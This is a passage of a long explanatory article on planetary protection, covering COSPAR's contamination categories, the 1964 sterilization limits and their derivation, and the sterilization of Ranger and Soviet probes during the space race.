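# Planetary protection standards: rules against a contamination that has never been observed

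## What contamination rules for spacecraft protect, and who makes them

Planetary protection is the policy and practice of preventing biological contamination between Earth and other bodies in the Solar System. Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another body, for instance bacteria inside a Mars rover. Back contamination means bringing possible extraterrestrial organisms to Earth, for instance in a tube of Martian soil. Scientists began asking for rules against both in the late 1950s, before any spacecraft had reached another world, and space agencies have followed some version of them ever since.

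Forward contamination is a concern because microbes can survive spaceflight. *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), a National Research Council report written for NASA, cites orbital experiments on spores of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. When shielded from the Sun's ultraviolet light, 25 percent of the spores survived a year in space and 1 percent survived six years. A typical flight to Mars takes less than a year, and the inside of a spacecraft is dark. Hardware assembled in a standard cleanroom still carries about a thousand bacterial spores per square metre. Without special measures, living microbes will therefore almost certainly be aboard when the craft arrives, though what happens to them afterwards is much harder to predict.

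### Two aims

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a non-governmental scientific body founded in 1958, sets the international standard. The current version of its policy, published in January 2026, has two objectives (COSPAR, 2026). Scientific study of the origin and evolution of life, and of the chemistry that leads up to it, "must not be compromised", and Earth must be protected from any hazard in the material that a returning spacecraft brings back.

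A mission that brings samples back from Mars can put both at risk. Earth microbes that survived the round trip could be mistaken for Martian ones in the laboratory, and any real Martian microbes could be a hazard to Earth. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) identifies these as the two concerns in returning the samples that NASA's Perseverance rover is collecting.

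Protecting Earth comes first, because people have nowhere else to live. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the legal basis for the rules, does not rank its requirements. However, *Goals of and Rationales for Planetary Protection Policies*, an interim report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found a consensus that protecting Earth's biosphere is the highest priority.

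The forward aim is to protect science. COSPAR wants Mars kept clean so that a researcher who finds a microbe there can trust the finding. The aim does not extend to protecting Martian microbes for their own sake. The policy has a time limit, which a rule for conserving an ecosystem would be unlikely to have. A body should stay uncontaminated for science during its period of biological exploration, which is 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa. COSPAR attributes the difference to how often missions are likely to visit, not to the vulnerability of any inhabitants. By this count, the period for the Viking 1 lander, launched in August 1975, ended in August 2025, although every later launch to Mars has started a period of its own.

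Keeping a planet clean for science also protects anything living there from contamination, for as long as the protection period lasts. Some scientists want the protection of alien life to be an aim in its own right. According to the National Research Council, an earlier group of its advisers on Europa had treated potential harm to Europan organisms as a concern alongside harm to research. The 2006 Mars report discusses the same question at length but limits its formal recommendations to the protection of science, largely because NASA had asked for advice that would fit the existing framework. In their interim report, the National Academies likewise set aside the claim that other worlds deserve preservation in their natural state.

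Even dead microbes matter because the rules protect research. Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues point out in *Biological contamination studies of lunar landing sites* that baking a spacecraft kills most of the cells on it but leaves their molecules behind. A sensitive instrument could mistake those molecules for traces of alien life. COSPAR therefore asks many missions to provide an inventory of the organic materials they carry, as well as to control living organisms.

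### Who does what

COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection reviews published research, drafts changes to the policy and recommends them to COSPAR's governing bodies. The panel has 25 members, according to *Planetary protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, 2023). They are a mix of independent scientists and representatives of space agencies, including those of the United States, Europe, Russia, China, India and Japan. The panel endorsed the 2026 version of the policy on 6 October 2025, and COSPAR's Bureau approved it on 7 November.

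The policy is voluntary, but states have treaty obligations to avoid harmful contamination and must supervise the private companies under their jurisdiction. Space agencies such as NASA and the European Space Agency turn the policy into engineering requirements for their own missions. The agencies therefore help write the rules they must follow, which keeps the rules practicable but also gives the agencies a say in their own regulation.

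### Categories I to V

COSPAR sorts missions into five categories according to where they are going and what they will do there.

| Category | Missions covered | Example | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Io, a volcanic moon of Jupiter | No biological controls |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest for the origin of life, where the chance of compromising later research is remote | Venus | A short plan, reports and an inventory of organic materials |
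| III | Flybys and orbiters of a body where that chance is significant | Mars, from orbit | Cleanroom assembly, plus a limit on either the chance of an accidental impact or the number of microbes aboard |
| IV | Landers and probes sent to such a body | Mars, on the surface | Cleanroom assembly and a measured limit on microbes, with stricter limits for some missions |
| V | Any mission that brings material back, in addition to its outbound category | Mars, as a restricted Earth return | No destructive impact on return; material stays contained until sterilized or shown to be safe |

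Mars appears three times because a mission's category depends on what the spacecraft will do as well as where it is going. The rules for orbiters mostly aim to prevent a crash, while those for landers focus on the microbes they carry. Landers on Mars fall into Category IVa if they do not search for living organisms, IVb if they do, and IVc if they investigate places where Earth microbes might be able to grow. Category V also has a lenient branch, "unrestricted" return, which allows samples from the Moon to come back without special containment because scientists agree that nothing lives there.

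Much in this scheme depends on whether the chance of contamination is "remote" or "significant". COSPAR calls the chance remote when a body has no environment in which Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or when they are very unlikely to reach one. It calls the chance significant when contamination has a plausible way to reach the evidence scientists are looking for and could corrupt it. These are judgments about places that nobody has examined closely, and a body's category can change as scientists learn more about it.

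Bioburden is the number of living microorganisms on or in a spacecraft, which engineers estimate from spore counts. Biologists use "spore" to mean a dormant, hardy form of certain bacteria, but the Mars rules use it for any microorganism that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows under set laboratory conditions. Perseverance left Earth with about 38,600 spores by this measure, according to *Estimating the Forward Contamination of Mars with a Microbial Survival Model* (Bischof, Moores and colleagues, 2025). The ordinary limit for the surfaces of a Mars lander is 300,000.

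A special region is a place on Mars where Earth organisms are likely to replicate, or where Martian life has a high potential to exist. For replication, COSPAR says a place must have both a temperature above −28°C and a water activity above 0.5, on a scale where pure water scores 1. Both thresholds include a margin below the known limits of life on Earth. COSPAR has not yet recognized any special region based on the potential for Martian life, because it has no specific information.

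### What "no observed harm" means

The National Research Council concluded that every mission to land or crash on Mars had "virtually certainly" delivered some viable Earth microbes, including the two Viking landers, which NASA baked before launch. The forward rules are meant to prevent Earth organisms from growing on Mars and contamination from spoiling an experiment in the search for life. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

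Most of the microbes that landed with spacecraft are probably dead. Bischof and colleagues modelled the survival of *Bacillus subtilis* at 14 landing and crash sites. On surfaces facing the Sun, ultraviolet light cut the population by a factor of about 10,000 in less than two hours of daylight. After one day the factor was around 10²⁰, which leaves no survivors from a starting population in the tens of thousands.

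Inside the spacecraft, however, the killing depends on low pressure and temperature. A component kept at 40°C becomes sterile within a few Martian days. One at −40°C still has about 1 percent of its microbes after a Martian year, and below about −63°C sterilization takes more than 25 Martian years, or 47 Earth years. Bischof and colleagues infer that some Earth microbes are probably still alive on Mars today, inside old spacecraft or under soil that blocks the light. In the journal version of the work, quoted in Universe Today's *How Long Could Earth Microbes Live on Mars?*, they write that small numbers might persist for several decades.

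This is a model of one bacterium, and other organisms may do better. *Survival of NASA Cleanroom Microbial Isolates Under Simulated Space and Martian Conditions* (2026) reports that fungal spores survived several of the conditions they would face on a Mars mission. Survival doesn't imply growth, which also needs water, nutrients and some warmth. How likely growth is on Mars remains unsettled. The National Academies' Committee on Planetary Protection scheduled a meeting for June 2026 to help NASA rank the factors that govern the release, survival and replication of Earth microbes on Mars (Cowing, 2026, *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars*).

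The National Research Council argued that the next spacecraft should be kept clean even though earlier ones have already delivered microbes to Mars. It compared the situation to a campsite where a dozen campers may each have risked a forest fire, and the thirteenth should still put the fire out. Each landing adds a small chance of reaching a spot where something can grow. The council also thought that any contamination so far was likely to be local, since sunlight would soon kill microbes blown about on Martian dust. An ocean under the ice of Europa would have no such barrier, and the National Academies expected microbes introduced there to contaminate all of it.

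The statement that no one has observed harm covers three quite different states of evidence.

In 1969 NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts and their lunar samples in case they had brought back something infectious. Extensive tests found no infection and no unexpected life, as *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* recounts, and scientists now know that the Moon is sterile. The absence of contamination doesn't show that the quarantine worked, because there were no microbes to contain. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports that the capsule vented on its way down and its interior was open to the Pacific, so any lunar microbes could have escaped.

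In other cases, people have barely looked for contamination, or have not looked at all. In 2004, Glavin and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether contamination from the Apollo astronauts was still detectable on the Moon, and proposed sending instruments to the old landing sites to find out. The gap matters more on Mars, where the National Academies judged in 2021 that investigations had addressed only "slightly" whether anything now lives on the surface. If missions have barely searched for living things of any origin, the lack of reports of Earth bacteria growing there is weak evidence that none are growing.

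Sometimes a search uses instruments that could not have found the harm. Each Viking lander heated Martian soil and analysed the gases for organic compounds. Glavin and colleagues estimated that a soil sample would have had to contain at least 100,000 microbes for the instruments to detect them. Before heat sterilization, each lander carried about 300,000 spores on its surfaces, so about a third of that number would have had to end up in the sample. The instruments did detect traces of cleaning solvent, which the scientists recognized as their own, but they could have missed a modest number of Earth microbes in the soil.

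Even with better instruments, someone would still have to work out where a microbe came from, which proved difficult in the one well-known case of a microbe apparently recovered from another world. Apollo 12 astronauts brought back the camera of Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had stood on the Moon for more than two years, and laboratory staff reported live *Streptococcus mitis*, a common human bacterium, in a piece of the camera's foam. They found nothing in other parts of the camera. The bacterium may have survived on the Moon, or someone may have introduced it in the laboratory. More than thirty years later, Glavin and colleagues treated the question as unresolved.

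On Mars, contamination could be even harder to tell from native life, because meteorites may have carried Earth bacteria there long before spacecraft did, and life on the two planets could even share an ancestor. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, a 2018 contribution to the debate over loosening the rules, takes the optimistic view that the microbes on spacecraft are known and that scientists can tell an Earth organism from a Martian one. That may well be right for familiar cleanroom bacteria, but nobody has had a Martian organism to test it on.

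## The first contamination limits, 1957 to 1964

The International Astronautical Federation raised the danger of contaminating other worlds at its 1956 congress in Rome, a year before Sputnik, as NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) recounts. The campaign that led to rules began a little later with Joshua Lederberg, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Wisconsin who would soon win a Nobel Prize.

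On 6 November 1957, a month after Sputnik's launch, Lederberg dined in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. There was a lunar eclipse, and the Soviet Union was celebrating the fortieth anniversary of its revolution. Haldane remarked that the Russians might plant a red star on the Moon to mark the occasion, and the two men calculated that people on Earth might be able to see a thermonuclear explosion there. Lederberg (1987), in *Sputnik + 30*, recalled that he found it depressing even to have to consider this. He feared that the superpowers would use space for propaganda, and that their first crude crash landings would contaminate places before biologists could study them.

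In December he sent memoranda titled *Lunar Biology* and *Cosmic Microbiology* to about a dozen prominent scientists, among them Detlev Bronk, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. On 8 February 1958, according to *On Mars*, a history of the planet's exploration, the Academy's Council urged scientists to plan lunar and planetary studies "with great care". It worried that contaminated spacecraft could "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". It also asked the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), an umbrella body for the world's scientific organizations, to help evaluate the danger and find ways to prevent it. The Council did not set a limit or name a method. Bronk deliberately left the next step to ICSU so that nobody would have to persuade other countries to accept an American proposal.

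*Moondust* (Lederberg and Cowie, 1958), published in *Science* that June, argued that dust on the Moon might preserve organic molecules from space, and perhaps even spores that had drifted between planets. Contamination mattered more on Mars. If Martian organisms turned out to contain DNA, biologists would want to know whether life there and on Earth had a common ancestor, and stray Earth bacteria would make that harder to determine. Lederberg and Cowie had no data on whether microbes would survive the trip, and they proposed experiments to find out. But they needed hardly any data to argue that people could spoil the Moon's dust for study years before they could collect it, since rockets could already hit the Moon but nobody could yet bring a sample back.

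### CETEX and the hand-over to COSPAR

ICSU set up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague on 12 and 13 May 1958 under the Belgian biochemist Marcel Florkin. It focused on the Moon, where it was concerned mainly with chemical and radioactive contamination. The members estimated that the entire lunar atmosphere weighed only 10 to 100 tons, so the exhaust from a single landing could transform it. A nuclear explosion might help geologists study the Moon's interior, but it could also spread radioactivity over the whole surface and spoil later analyses. The members thought microbes were unlikely to grow without air or water. They also doubted that lunar dust held living spores, since solar radiation would have destroyed them. This conclusion removed one of Lederberg and Cowie's reasons for keeping the Moon clean. Lederberg conceded decades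 later that the lunar surface had been the wrong place to look for unweathered material from space.

CETEX wanted precautions to prevent any craft from landing on Mars, by design or by accident, unless its builders had first sterilized it. It considered similar precautions for Venus. The members believed that Mars had water, nitrogen, carbon oxides and sunlight, and inferred that Earth microbes might grow there. They relied entirely on observations from Earth. Even in 1964, estimates of Martian surface pressure ranged from 10 to 80 millibars, all above the actual figure of about 6.

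Histories disagree on whether CETEX produced a code of conduct. *On Mars* says that ICSU adopted the committee's proposed standards in October 1958. NASA's later history says that CETEX lacked the data for "a specific code of conduct" and recommended that ICSU gather experts to work on one. In both accounts, there were no numerical limits. CETEX also held that sterilization would be needed only temporarily, as one would expect of a rule meant to protect an experiment.

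ICSU founded COSPAR that same October. CETEX met once more, in March 1959, and then left the subject to the new committee. COSPAR's founders wanted it as independent of governments as possible, but the Soviets soon threatened to pull out, and the founders had to guarantee the Soviet Union and the United States a vice-presidency each.

### NASA's first policy

The Americans moved faster. The Academy had created a Space Science Board in June 1958, and Lederberg, a member, gathered a group of West Coast scientists that included the young astronomer Carl Sagan. In February 1959 the group concluded that rigorous decontamination was essential and feasible. In June a committee under Lederberg, with members from NASA, General Electric and the US Army's biological laboratories, agreed that it was feasible. The board sent the committee's recommendations to NASA on 14 September, and a month later NASA's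 administrator, Keith Glennan, promised to do his best to follow them. Less than two years after the dinner in Calcutta, Abe Silverstein, who ran the agency's space flight programmes, wrote to its centres that payloads "which might impact a celestial body must be sterilized before launching".

Two scientists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had objected that summer. Leslie Meredith asked how much use it was to clean the rest of a probe if the insides of its resistors and transistors stayed dirty. John Townsend doubted that anyone knew enough to say whether space exploration endangered the planets, and he noted that Goddard lacked the biologists and cleanrooms for the job.

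Silverstein recommended ethylene oxide, a gas that in one test reached the inside pages of a New York telephone directory with an anvil on top of it. But the gas could not reliably get through solid plastic or ceramic. Researchers at the Army laboratories sterilized the surfaces of 150 electronic components with it, then ground the parts up and put them in broth. *Avoiding the Contamination of Mars* (Horowitz, 1966) reports that microbes grew from 21 of them. Heat could reach microbes inside the parts, but it could also ruin the electronics.

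The biologists who pressed for sterilization stood to gain from it. Lederberg wanted a space programme driven by military and political rivalry to include basic biology, and fear of contamination was a good argument for funding that research. He made the case again in 1960 in *Exobiology*, using a word he had coined for the study of life beyond Earth. His Stanford laboratory, which began work on life-detecting instruments around then, received more than $500,000 in grants.

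Their interest in future experiments did not always favour stricter rules, because any instrument bound for Mars would also have to survive the sterilization. The electronics of one mass spectrometer under development seemed unlikely to withstand the recommended 24 hours at 135°C. Norman Horowitz, a Caltech geneticist in Lederberg's group who was helping to design a life detector, suggested that spacecraft might not need a final baking. He calculated that a crash that broke the components into pieces a millimetre in radius would release only about 1.5 percent of the bacteria inside them.

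Horowitz also disagreed with the group about back contamination. He argued that a Martian sample could start an epidemic only if Mars had microbes, they were dangerous to humans, and people could not cope with them once they escaped. He thought each condition improbable, and all three together so unlikely that he would rather accept the risk than die without seeing a sample. Aaron Novick, another member, replied angrily with the example of the myxoma virus, which at first killed 99 percent of Australia's rabbits. Horowitz's conclusion follows if his three guesses are right, but nobody had evidence for any of them. The Space Science Board recommended a "stringent" quarantine for returned samples, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*.

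By 1963 NASA had adopted policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus on the board's advice. COSPAR followed them in 1964, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), and continued to follow NASA's lead for decades.

### What COSPAR adopted in 1964

In February 1964 a COSPAR group on the harmful effects of space experiments urged launching nations to send only flybys to Mars for the time being. In May a smaller study group met in Florence to decide how sterile a lander would have to be. Its members included Florkin, Sagan, Lawrence Hall of NASA and the Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii, who was ill and missed the meeting.

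In COSPAR's papers from that month, the study group gives a practical reason for letting biologists go first. Biological experiments do little harm to later geological ones. An unsterilized geological probe, however, can permanently ruin later biological experiments, because any instrument able to detect life would also respond to bacteria from Earth.

To show how far a small lapse could go, the group imagined one organism on Mars that divides every 30 days. If none of its descendants died, they would roughly equal the bacterial population of the Earth after eight years. The group offered this only as an illustration, and its assumptions strongly favor the bacteria. In laboratory tests, every soil sample contained some microbes that could survive simulated Martian conditions, but researchers had demonstrated growth only in simulations with more moisture and organic matter than Mars was likely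 to have on average.

COSPAR's Executive Council passed Resolution 26.5 on 20 May 1964, and the resolution was included in a United Nations report (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, 2024). Its text, reproduced in *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017), accepts two limits as "tentatively recommended interim objectives", which were based on a third number that the resolution does not mention.

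| The chance that ... | Limit | Status in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| a single living organism is aboard a craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere | less than 1 in 10,000 for each craft | In Resolution 26.5 |
| an unsterilized flyby or orbiter hits the planet by accident | 3 in 100,000 or less for each craft | In Resolution 26.5 |
| all missions together contaminate the planet during its biological exploration | 1 in 1,000 | A working assumption; COSPAR adopted it formally in 1969 |

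The first limit is much stricter than a 1 in 10,000 limit on contamination would be, because an organism aboard a lander must still get out, survive and multiply before it contaminates anything.

The Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments, to which the Florence specialists reported, had also proposed that COSPAR ask the United Nations to declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", where biological research would take priority over all else until new information justified a change, but Resolution 26.5 has no such clause. The study group recommended the Martian standards for Venus too, since it could not rule out contamination of the clouds. For the Moon, it asked only for cleanroom assembly and a final gas treatment, except that drills needed rigorous sterilization in case microbes could grow tens of metres down.

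### Sharing one risk among many missions

The study group got its numbers from a method devised by Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, who published it the following year. The method starts with the risk from the whole exploration programme and works back to the risk from each spacecraft.

If each of N missions has the same small chance p of contaminating Mars, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. When Np is small, this is very nearly 1 − Np, so the total risk is about Np. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000 over 100 missions, the number of missions COSPAR would assume in 1969, the risk per mission must therefore average less than about 1 in 100,000.

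Sagan and Coleman (1966), in *Avoiding the Contamination of Mars*, assumed that biologists would need a fixed number of successful experiments, after which contamination would be acceptable. The protected period was therefore originally meant to end when those experiments were complete. The National Research Council notes that COSPAR later changed the period to a fixed number of years.

*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which a NASA contractor wrote after a meeting in December 1965, lists the values Sagan and Coleman used. They accepted a total risk of 1 in 1,000 and allotted half of it, 1 in 2,000, to landers and the other half to flybys and orbiters combined, a split they described as arbitrary.

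Sagan and Coleman expected 30 flybys and orbiters and assumed that any unsterilized craft that hit Mars would contaminate it. Dividing 0.0005 by 30 gives a permitted chance of impact of about 1.7 in 100,000 for each flyby or orbiter.

The landers take a few more steps:

1. Biologists need 1,200 successful experiments, and each lander carries 20.
2. A lander has a 0.9 chance of working after it touches down, and each experiment aboard then has about a 0.1 chance of success. An average lander thus yields 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 successes.
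3. The programme needs 1,200 ÷ 1.8, or about 667 landers.
4. Each may have a chance of 0.0005 ÷ 667, or about 7.5 in 10 million, of contaminating Mars.
5. An organism released on Mars has an estimated 1 in 100 chance of multiplying and spreading. A lander may therefore release 0.000075 organisms on average, which amounts to a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of releasing one.

Sagan and Coleman's published answers were roughly twice as high, largely because they used the wrong kind of logarithm, as noted in the critique. The Florence group used slightly different values and got 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000. The group also applied the lander limit to organisms aboard the craft, although the formula concerns organisms that escape. The two are the same only if everything aboard escapes.

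The weak point is the 667 landers, a number the critique calls unrealistic, particularly for a programme of about ten years. It also finds the number inconsistent with 30 flybys and orbiters, since every lander needs a carrier craft that could itself hit the planet. Under Sagan and Coleman's other assumptions, COSPAR's own limit implies about 555 lander launches. With a more plausible 30 landers, the same reasoning would have allowed about a 1 in 600 chance of an organism aboard. *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* (Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, 1968) later described the standard as allowing for as many as 60 missions, which is the number needed for 1,200 experiments at 20 per lander if every one of them works.

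By the reasoning used to set it, the 1964 limit for landers was probably ten or twenty times too strict. This matters less than it seems to, because the other inputs were at least as uncertain. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) put the uncertainty in several of the relevant probabilities at a factor of 100 or more.

### Did 1 in 10,000 come from the limits of dry heat?

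In a September 2026 directive, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave a different account of the number's origin. He wrote that COSPAR's threshold was "simply based" on how much engineers of the 1960s could achieve with dry heat (reproduced in Cowing 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). If so, the limit had little to do with Mars, and better technology or better science would be a good reason to replace it.

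Sagan, who was at the Florence meeting, and his co-authors gave a different account of how the number was set. They wrote that each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the formula, the group calculated the result, and further rounds of discussion brought it to 1 in 10,000. They were defending the standard against critics, so they had a reason to make the process sound orderly, but COSPAR's figures are close to Sagan and Coleman's, which supports the account.

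A chapter in *Avoiding the Contamination of Mars* derives NASA's heating schedule from the goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance that one organism survives on a spacecraft. Clean assembly and decontamination should leave no more than 100 million organisms, so reaching that goal takes twelve successive tenfold reductions. Each reduction takes two hours at 135°C, so the spacecraft needs 24 hours of heating.

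Heating can lower the risk below 1 in 10,000, and two more hours would bring it to 1 in 100,000. The 1965 critique used the extreme example of a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. If 30 landers shared the risk, fifteen tenfold reductions would be enough, which would take 30 hours in the oven at NASA's rate.

Still, Isaacman's claim has some merit. The real constraint was how much heat the electronics could withstand, and the Florence group kept it in mind. Its report says that the acceptable risk must not make exploration "impossibly difficult", and that its limits were "attainable by known means". In 1961, before COSPAR had set any numerical limit, engineers had already settled on heating parts of NASA's Ranger lunar probes at 125°C for 24 hours. The Florence estimates may well have drifted towards what engineers already thought they could do. NASA's policies also came before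 COSPAR's, and Hall may have brought a figure with him. Feasibility therefore probably helped to shape the limit, but Isaacman's phrase "simply based" is wrong.

Others had proposed different limits. A 1960 study had put the acceptable chance of landing a living organism at 1 in a million per mission, which Sagan and Coleman called arbitrary. A recalculation in 1963 gave about 1 in 40,000. Nautilus' *How the Cold War Created Astrobiology* describes the 1 in 10,000 standard as somewhat arbitrary too. That description better fits the 1 in 1,000 figure behind the standard, because nobody derived that figure from anything. Sagan and his co-authors called it a measure of "our commitment" to exploring Mars before contaminating it, and they could imagine that commitment being uncertain by a factor of 100.

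Isaacman's directive also changes what the 1 in 10,000 refers to. Resolution 26.5 limits the chance that a living organism is aboard, but the directive describes the original limit as a chance of exposing another world to Earth life "that could survive and proliferate". If, as Sagan and Coleman estimated, 1 in 100 released organisms would multiply and spread, a lander that met the 1964 limit had at most a 1 in a million chance of contaminating Mars. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on contamination itself would be about a hundred times looser.

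## Soviet and American probes during the space race

COSPAR had no way of enforcing the limits it adopted in 1964, and a country that skipped sterilizing its spacecraft was unlikely to get caught. In practice the limits applied to two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, which were racing each other to the Moon and the planets. Sterilizing a spacecraft took time and could damage it, as NASA had already learned from Ranger, a series of Moon probes that it had begun to sterilize before COSPAR set any limit.

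### The baked Rangers

NASA's order to sterilize spacecraft came too late to affect Ranger's original design. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the project, therefore had to kill the microbes in a 326-kilogram spacecraft whose parts had not been chosen for heat resistance. George Hobby, a JPL biologist, estimated that about 85 percent of the electronic components and 90 percent of the other components would survive 24 hours at 125°C.

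Sterilizing a Ranger spacecraft, according to NASA's history, began with baking the components. Technicians started assembling the spacecraft eight or nine months before launch. They repeatedly took it apart for tests and repairs, which could let microbes back in, so they cleaned it with alcohol. Shortly before launch they sealed it in the rocket's nose cone, filled the cone with ethylene oxide for 11 hours, and flushed it with filtered nitrogen for two more. Any repair that broke the seal meant repeating the gas treatment, and enough repairs could make the mission miss its launch window. James Burke, Ranger's project manager, ranked reliability first among 16 competing requirements and sterilization fourteenth.

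Rangers 3, 4 and 5 were sterilized with both heat and gas, and all three failed in 1962. Ranger 3 missed the Moon by 23,000 miles, Ranger 4 went out of control and crashed on the far side, and Ranger 5 lost power and missed. According to Drew Ex Machina's *Ranger NASA's First Successful Moon Program Eventually* (2021), a NASA board of inquiry that reported in November 1962 blamed sterilization for many of the system failures and urged NASA to abandon it immediately. The board also found the design needlessly complicated and the workmanship not good enough for it, according to the encyclopedia article *Ranger 6*.

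Engineers have argued since the Ranger missions about whether heat sterilization caused the probes' failures. Pugel (2022) interviewed veteran NASA engineers for *Planetary Protection, Parts, and Perception* and traced their distrust of heat sterilization to Ranger. She calls the belief that it caused the failures a myth, because most of them had other causes.

The flight record mostly supports her. Rangers 1 and 2 had failed in Earth orbit without going through the full treatment. Ranger 3 had trouble with both its launch rocket and the spacecraft, and a type of diode used on the early probes shed flakes of gold plating, which may explain some of the faults (*Ranger program*, encyclopedia article). *Early Lunar Missions* (Burke, 2013) treats the failures mainly as a lesson in project management. Ranger 6 then flew without the baking and also failed.

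Rangers 7, 8 and 9, which were also not sterilized with heat, succeeded. But the board had recommended a simpler mission, more backup systems and tougher testing along with an end to sterilization, so their success doesn't show which change mattered. Heat may well have weakened some parts, but nobody has shown that it caused a mission to fail.

NASA stopped heating Ranger components in November 1962 and later stopped using sterilizing gas as well. A September 1963 policy made both changes official and called only for protecting the Moon against "widespread or excessive contamination". NASA reasoned that Earth microbes were extremely unlikely to reproduce on the surface, and that any growth below it would stay local. President Kennedy had also promised to land a man on the Moon, and any astronaut would carry microbes there.

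These reasons were good, but CETEX had made much the same point as the first in 1958, before NASA ordered any sterilization. By 1963 NASA had to prepare for a crewed landing and explain a string of failures, which probably did more to change its position than any discovery about the Moon. In May 1964 COSPAR's study group still wanted a final gas treatment for lunar craft. *Protecting planets from us* (DiGregorio, 2012) reports that the Rangers that reached the Moon after that were unsterilized.

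NASA kept the requirement for planets, but in the 1960s this was much easier to meet because its planetary missions were flybys, which could comply by avoiding impact. *Planetary Quarantine*, a review Lawrence Hall wrote as NASA's quarantine officer, lists Mariner 4 as unsterilized, with about 200,000 spores on its surfaces when it left for Mars in 1964. It passed 9,850 kilometres from the planet. NASA's good record during the space race comes from avoiding impact, since it did not have to sterilize a planetary lander until Viking in the 1970s.

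### What the Soviet Union said it did

The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959, a month before NASA had a sterilization policy. The last stage of its rocket followed half an hour later. The Soviet Union said that it had decontaminated the probe and that the marker plaques aboard had landed safely. If the plaques survived the impact, any microbes that the decontamination had missed probably did too.

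That November, Carl Sagan asked G. F. Gause of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences about sterilization. Gause assured him that both the instrument package and the rocket stage had been sterile when they went to the Moon. When Sagan pressed him for details, Gause said that every manufacturer of canned food knew the methods, that he himself knew only what the newspaper *Izvestia* had printed, and that drug companies don't share trade secrets with competitors either. These answers were inconsistent, because Gause claimed to know only what had been published but implied that he was withholding secrets. Sagan believed that Gause knew far more than he said.

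The Americans also kept some of their work secret. NASA published a good deal about how it built and cleaned its spacecraft, but the Army laboratories that helped it with sterilization also worked on biological weapons, and much of their research stayed classified. When Lederberg wanted to send a Soviet colleague the minutes of his group's meetings, the director of the Space Science Board strongly advised against it.

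Soviet scientists published laboratory work on sterilization. V. I. Vashkov gave a fuller account of how they treated actual Mars landers in a talk to COSPAR's quarantine panel in Madrid in May 1972, after several Soviet craft had already arrived.

| Craft | What reached the target | Soviet account of its sterilization |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 2 | Hit the Moon, September 1959 | A claim at the time, without a method |
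| Zond 2 | May have hit Mars in 1965, after losing radio contact | Outsiders still seeking details in 1967 |
| Venera 3 | Hit Venus in March 1966, after losing radio contact | Outsiders still seeking details in 1967; later a general statement that Venus craft had heat treatment |
| Mars 2 | Crashed on Mars, November 1971 | Vashkov's description of Mars landers, six months later |
| Mars 3 | Landed on Mars, December 1971, and soon fell silent | The same |

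Vashkov said that workers sterilized individual parts of the landers with heat or radiation, depending on what each part could withstand. He did not give the temperature or the time. They assembled each lander in a cleanroom under ultraviolet lamps, then exposed the whole lander to a mixture of ethylene oxide and methyl bromide for six hours at 50°C. A plastic bag holding a little of the gas kept the lander clean until it had left the atmosphere.

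This is close to what JPL did with Ranger, and it has the same weakness, which is that only the treatment before the gas can sterilize the insides of solid parts. Hall's review gives the radiation dose as 2.5 million rads. This must be right, because the 2.5 millirads printed in NASA's history is less than three weeks of natural background radiation and would have killed nothing. Soviet researchers had found 2.5 million rads sufficient for radio parts carrying fairly resistant spores, though another published estimate put the necessary dose at 10 million.

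Hall heard Vashkov speak in Madrid and thought he answered questions frankly. He trusted the account more because it agreed with several Soviet publications. NASA's history describes three of them. Vashkov wrote or co-wrote two, and Imshenetskii, the Soviet member of COSPAR's study group, wrote the third with a colleague. The agreement between these sources makes it unlikely that Vashkov was improvising, but it isn't independent evidence of what happened to the spacecraft.

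The Soviet research appears to be real. The publications describe experiments on diodes, capacitors and relays, and tests in which the gas mixture was two and a half times as effective against one kind of spore as a mixture of ethylene oxide and Freon. But the claim that workers applied these methods properly to Mars 2, Venera 3 or any other craft that flew remains an assertion. Even the microbial sampling that Vashkov described was done on a model of the spacecraft.

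The question soon mattered much less for Venus. Venera 7 confirmed in 1970 that the surface was extremely hot, and NASA cut its estimate of the chance that a microbe could grow there by a factor of 100,000.

### Does one side's care matter if the other is careless?

In 1967 *Science* published two papers arguing that the United States should relax its rules. The first, *Planetary Contamination I* (Horowitz, Sharp and Davies, 1967), described Mars as more hostile to life than scientists had supposed. It argued that microbes sealed inside solid parts would probably never get out, and would be unlikely to infect the planet if they did, so sterilizing surfaces would be enough.

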